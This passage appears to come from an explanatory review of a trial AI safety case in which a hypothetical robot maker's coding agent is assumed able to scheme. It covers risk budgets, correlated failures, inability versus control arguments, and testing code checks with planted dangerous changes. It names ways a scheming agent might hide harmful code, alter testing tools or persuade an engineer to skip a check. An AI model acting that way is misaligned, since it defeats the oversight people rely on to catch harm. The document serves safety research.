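The rule may therefore fail Ashby's test, in which the same state must always lead to the same later states. Two agents with the same model version, scaffold and permissions could behave differently if one had six weeks of notes about its reviewers and the other had none. RobotCorp could add the agent's stored notes to the list, but they change with every task, so it would never finish testing. It could also delete the notes every week, or test whether they make any difference. RobotCorp can choose which items to put in the rule, but it has to run tests to find out whether the agent's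 behaviour depends on anything else.

### One chance in 10,000

The main claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Under this definition, an accident that injured only one worker would not count.

The definition counts harm over the whole life of the robots that contain the agent's code. A robot that leaves the factory next month could hurt somebody in six years. The three months must therefore refer to the period when the agent writes code, though the claim's wording suggests that the harm must happen then.

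Barrett and colleagues divide the allowance among three sources of harm. Scheming here means that the agent intentionally and secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions.

| Source of harm | Maximum chance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| A person's malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case, outside the trial |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case, outside the trial |
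| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

The shares add up correctly:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 4/40,000 = 1/10,000.

The authors require each possible harm to go into exactly one category so that they can add the shares. The sum is still a safe upper bound if categories overlap, because the chance that at least one of two events *A* and *B* happens is never more than P(*A*) + P(*B*). Counting a harm twice therefore only makes the total too cautious. Leaving a harm out is a bigger problem. When a harm has several causes, the authors assign it to the main one, but they admit that they have not tried this rule on mixed cases. If an employee and the agent both contributed to an accident, the people writing each safety case might assume that the other case covered it.

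The authors next divide the allowance for scheming between harm through the robots' code and harm through the agent's direct actions on RobotCorp's own computers. They say they have not set the shares, but they already allow the first route a chance of up to 1 in 40,000. That is the entire allowance, so nothing is left for the second route.

For harm through the robots' code, the case relies mainly on checks before merging and physical safeguards on the robots. Some made-up figures show how these could combine. Suppose the agent writes one dangerous change in three months, the checks miss 1 such change in 100, and the safeguards fail to stop 1 in 400 of those that get through. The chance of harm is then

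1/100 × 1/400 = 1/40,000,

which is right at the limit. But this calculation works only if the safeguards are no more likely to fail when the checks have failed. If the people who designed both had misunderstood how fast the arm can safely move, every change that got past the checks might also get past the safeguards. The chance would then be 1 in 100, or 400 times too high. Barrett and colleagues list such a shared weakness among the code checks as an open and serious objection to their own case.

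They also list as an open objection that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The person who examined the decision recorded understanding the figure's derivation "not at all" and said the decision depended on the figure. A target like this is partly a choice about how much risk people will accept, but RobotCorp would still need to explain why its employees and customers should accept it.

### Ten thousand robot makers

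The figure looks different if the system is the whole industry. Suppose *N* companies use such an agent, and each has a chance *p* of causing unacceptable harm through three months of its work. The expected number of companies that cause harm is *N* × *p*. With 10,000 companies that each just meet RobotCorp's limit, this is

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.

Every company could truthfully say that it had met its target, but the industry should still expect about one accident causing a death or similarly serious harm for every three months of use. The accidents might happen years after the agent wrote the code.

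This assumes that all 10,000 companies use the agent about as much as RobotCorp does, that each is right at the limit, and that their estimates are correct. It counts the companies that have an accident, and one company could have several. It does not assume that the companies fail independently, because the average is the same either way.

Independence does affect how the harm is spread. If the companies' failures are independent, the chance that none of them causes harm is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. At the other extreme, if a single hidden flaw in the model would make all of them fail together, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 10,000 companies cause harm, and otherwise none would. The average number of harmful companies is still one. But if they all failed and each lost just over $10 million,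 the total loss would be more than $100 billion, and every robot maker would be trying to recall its products at the same time.

Companies can also make the same mistake in their estimates. If they all used the same test, and it made their checks look ten times as good as they were, the true chance that each company is harmful might be 1 in 1,000. The expected number of harmful companies would then be ten.

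An earlier paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons to take shared failures seriously. It notes that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time. It also describes the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which the security company's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage did not involve AI, but it shows how one supplier's mistake can affect many customers at once.

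RobotCorp has a good reason to draw the system boundary around itself, because it doesn't control the other companies, but a regulator or Google has an equally good reason to include them all. If a regulator wanted the chance of any harm across the industry to be 1 in 10,000, and the companies failed independently, each company would need to reduce its own chance to about 1 in 100 million. So whether RobotCorp's target is strict enough depends on which system somebody is trying to protect.

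The trial team noticed something similar. The member who examined the system listed harms beyond RobotCorp as only partly understood, such as a whole industry coming to treat coding agents as normal for dangerous products. This member judged that the decision did not depend on this gap and passed it to the colleague examining how the team had framed the decision, who listed no gaps.

### Oversight that a customer does not receive

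Google DeepMind's argument, which the team had hoped to reuse, was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, because it rests on what the model cannot do. A control argument says instead that the people and safeguards around a model would stop it. In outline, the argument ran like this:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would have to be very good at hiding its actions and would need some understanding of its own situation.
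2. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both of these abilities.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

*Gemini 2.5*, Google's report on the model (2025), likewise concludes that it is unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

The first step of the argument depends on somebody watching the model. Google DeepMind assumed that its staff would oversee the model about as well as companies oversee their employees. A model under less oversight might not need to hide anything, so Barrett and colleagues think the argument was really about control. They add that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". RobotCorp could buy the exact model that Google DeepMind tested and still have no reason to accept the conclusion.

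The two companies also had different harms in mind. Google DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the earlier review defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. An accident that cost RobotCorp $50 million would be five times its limit but far too small to count as severe.

It was also unclear which system the original argument was about. The reviewers could not tell whether it covered only the model or included its tools, memory and safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment", which could have meant within its own offices or across the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers therefore wrote their own description of the system, with eleven components ranging from the person who sets the task to the procedure for handling incidents. They concluded that Google DeepMind's tests had covered only one of the eleven,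 the language model.

In Google DeepMind's defence, it wrote about its own use of the model and did not offer the argument to robot makers. The reviewers praised the argument for being clearer than most public arguments about AI safety. They could not establish whether the company had used it to make a decision or had published it as research. They had little contact with the company, which may have a fuller description that it did not publish. Barrett led both the review and the RobotCorp trial, so the trial does not independently confirm the review's criticisms. The point about oversight doesn't need independent confirmation, because anyone can see it in the first step of the argument.

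Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component, including the conditions under which each claim holds. The car and railway industries already do this, and the Ariane inquiry asked for something similar. Doing this will be harder for a general-purpose model. The maker of a railway signal knows roughly where people will install it, while Google would have to write conditions for customers whose uses it cannot foresee. Even a short list of conditions would have helped RobotCorp if it had included how much oversight the argument depended on.

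### Simplifications that are true enough

Every safety case simplifies, so somebody has to decide which simplifications are acceptable. Bloomfield and the trial team took their answer from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who studies how inaccurate models can improve understanding. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she calls a representation a "felicitous falsehood" when it deliberately departs from the truth and is useful because it does.

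In one of Elgin's examples, physicists treat the molecules of a gas as perfect spheres. They aren't perfect spheres, but their actual shapes make no difference to the relation between the gas's pressure and its volume. In another, physicists study a dripping tap by ignoring gravity and treating the thread of water just before a drop breaks off as a line with no width. This lets them see why drops of many different liquids have the same shape when they break away. Elgin thinks a perfectly detailed calculation, even if somebody could do it, would hide this pattern among facts about particular taps.

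A simplification that suits one purpose may be useless for another. A review of Elgin's book *True Enough* mentions that astronomers may treat planets as single points when they calculate orbits. That simplification would not help an engineer trying to land on a planet.

Philosophers disagree about how much credit the falsehoods themselves deserve. Le Bihan (2019), in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, argues that they are valuable only as a means to understanding. The disagreement makes little difference to a safety case, because on either view engineers have to check that a simplification is good enough for the decision they are making.

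In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) brought the idea into safety engineering, arguing that hazard analyses, diagrams and risk models always leave things out. Barrett and colleagues then distinguished a felicitous falsehood from a useful assumption. People adopt an assumption to get on with their reasoning, and it may turn out to be true, but they know from the start that a felicitous falsehood is not.

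The team tested four candidates, all from Google DeepMind's argument, and none of them qualified.

| Candidate | Why it did not qualify |
|---|---|
| An AI hides its actions as a person would | Nobody had shown that the two are alike, and an AI might use methods that no person would |
| Oversight works as well on an AI as on employees | An AI works faster and produces more, and nobody had measured the effect |
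| Understanding one's own situation has exactly three parts | Nobody had given evidence that the list was complete |
| A model without both abilities cannot cause unacceptable harm | Some harms do not require them |

The Knight Capital accident described in the earlier review shows what is wrong with the last candidate. In August 2012 the trading firm installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The software did this without hiding anything or understanding its situation. This candidate is therefore false in the very cases a robot maker has to worry about, whereas the gas model is false only about details that don't affect the answer.

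The other three candidates failed for a different reason. People can call something a felicitous falsehood only if they know roughly how it differs from the truth and why the difference is harmless. Nobody knew how an AI's ability to hide differs from a person's, so nobody could say the difference was harmless. These candidates were guesses, and the argument depended on them being true.

The team turned three of the candidates into objections that the safety case would have to answer. They had already replaced the one about oversight. Nobody had put a number on that assumption, so nothing could have shown it to be wrong, and the team decided that it gave the case no support. Instead, testers would plant dangerous changes in the code and measure what proportion the checks caught. This measurement is more useful to RobotCorp than an assumption that sounds reasonable, because the result could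 turn out to be too low.

The safety case contains a better candidate that the team did not test, a description of the agent as a hostile programmer who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. This may well exaggerate the agent's abilities and aims. But the exaggeration errs on the side of caution, and it helps engineers notice any check that works only if the reviewer is cleverer than the agent. The description also says that the agent cannot alter the tools that test its code. That part has to be true, because an error there would make RobotCorp less safe than it believes.

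Barrett and colleagues were more generous in a second, sketchier trial, on the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accepted all four of their examples as felicitous falsehoods, one with a reservation. The four included the claim that nobody can inspect or list all the goals that a model has learned from current training methods. Barrett and colleagues seem to think this claim is true, in which case it is not a falsehood. The category would be more useful if people had to say what was inaccurate in each example.

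### One comparison used in two ways

Neither Elgin's models nor Checkland's have to be accurate. But Elgin's usually have a target, which they deliberately misrepresent. The gas model is about gases, and a gas that behaved differently would show that the model was not true enough. Checkland's models have no such target, so it makes sense to ask whether one leads to good questions, but not whether it is true enough.

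The trial team used one comparison, between a scheming agent and a disloyal employee, in both ways. In Google DeepMind's argument, it was supposed to justify treating an AI's ability to hide as if it were a person's, but it was not true enough for that use.

The team also read guidance on disloyal employees from the National Protective Security Authority, a British government body, and found several things that the RobotCorp case had missed. The agent might influence RobotCorp's staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems. According to the guidance, a disloyal employee also needs motivation as well as capability and opportunity. The RobotCorp case covers motivation only briefly because it assumes that the agent has bad goals.

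These discoveries do not depend on how similar an agent is to a person. "Could the agent talk an engineer into skipping a check?" is a good question even if agents and disloyal employees have almost nothing else in common. When the comparison is used to raise questions like this, it is close to one of Checkland's models. But if RobotCorp decides that the chance is 1 in a million and adds it to the total, that figure is a claim about its own staff and agent, and it can be wrong.

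### Does the case work only because its boundary is narrow?

An argument can be coherent and still be wrong, especially if its authors have left out whatever does not fit. Bloomfield warns that an account with no connection to evidence is a delusion, however coherent. Barrett and colleagues list questions that reviewers can use to detect this problem, including "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?"

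A reviewer can test a boundary by putting back the part it left out and looking for steps in the argument that no longer work. The town that drew its boundary at the sewage outfall would have failed this test once someone included the river.

The authors recorded no problems of this kind in their safety case. Elsewhere in the document, however, they say that their decision to leave misuse to a separate case might, in real engineering, indicate a failure to choose the right risks. Their own question is a good way to examine that decision.

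The main claim covers misuse. It allots half of the total risk to harm from a person's malice and a quarter to the agent's mistakes, but it leaves the arguments for both to safety cases that the project did not write. The trial therefore includes arguments for only the remaining quarter. This would be acceptable if the other safety cases existed and were sound, but in the trial they don't exist. A manager who read only the main claim might think that somebody had already dealt with malicious employees.

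Putting misuse back also affects the team's argument about scheming, which is coherent partly because it leaves out the malicious employee. The checks on the agent's code depend on the agent being unable to alter the testing tools. If an employee who was allowed to alter them did so, a dangerous change might pass checks that would have caught the agent acting alone. RobotCorp's measurements of how well the checks work against the agent would not apply to the agent and the employee together.

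Barrett and colleagues could reply that nobody can cover everything in one safety case, and the RobotCorp case states its exclusion openly, as Kelly advises. That is a fair defence of having two safety cases, but someone still has to address the harms an employee and an agent could cause together. Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, most of these harms would go to the misuse case, so whoever wrote that case would need to list the checks that both cases rely on and test them against this combination.

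Narrowing the system in a safety case is sound when the company has made the real system smaller by taking away access. The team restricted the agent to the programmers who write the robots' software, which reduced what it could damage, provided that RobotCorp enforces the restriction. Leaving malicious employees out of the safety case changes only the description, because they could still work at the company. One restriction in the trial falls between these two cases. The agent is not supposed to have any part in the safety case or in the decision about it, but according to the paper this is only a policy for now, so a breach could go unnoticed.

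### What the team did not test

RobotCorp has no robots, code or accident records. The authors wrote that somebody still has to gather the evidence planned for each code check. They did not estimate the remaining risk, say how confident anyone should be, or expect the argument to be logically valid at this stage. The trial therefore does not show whether the true chance of harm would be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10.

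The team also designed tests of whether a manager understands the system. In one, the manager explains it to a colleague without notes and then answers questions for fifteen minutes. In others, the manager looks for errors planted in an analysis, or predicts what would happen if RobotCorp halved the number of people overseeing the agent. Nobody has taken these tests, but team members reported that writing down what they understood made them admit gaps, even though they had worked on the safety case.

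The authors' main finding is that their method led them to improve the system, the decision and the argument. Their step-by-step record shows what changed and what prompted the changes. But one of the authors invented the method, and no second team tackled the same problem with an ordinary safety case. As with SSM, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from several capable people spending three months on the problem.

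A real robot maker could fill some of these gaps with fairly little work, starting with the planted changes. If the checks caught all of 100 planted changes, the true proportion they miss could still be as high as 3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the checks miss fewer than 1 in 100, the company would need to plant about 300 changes and catch them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of dangerous change that the testers had thought to plant.
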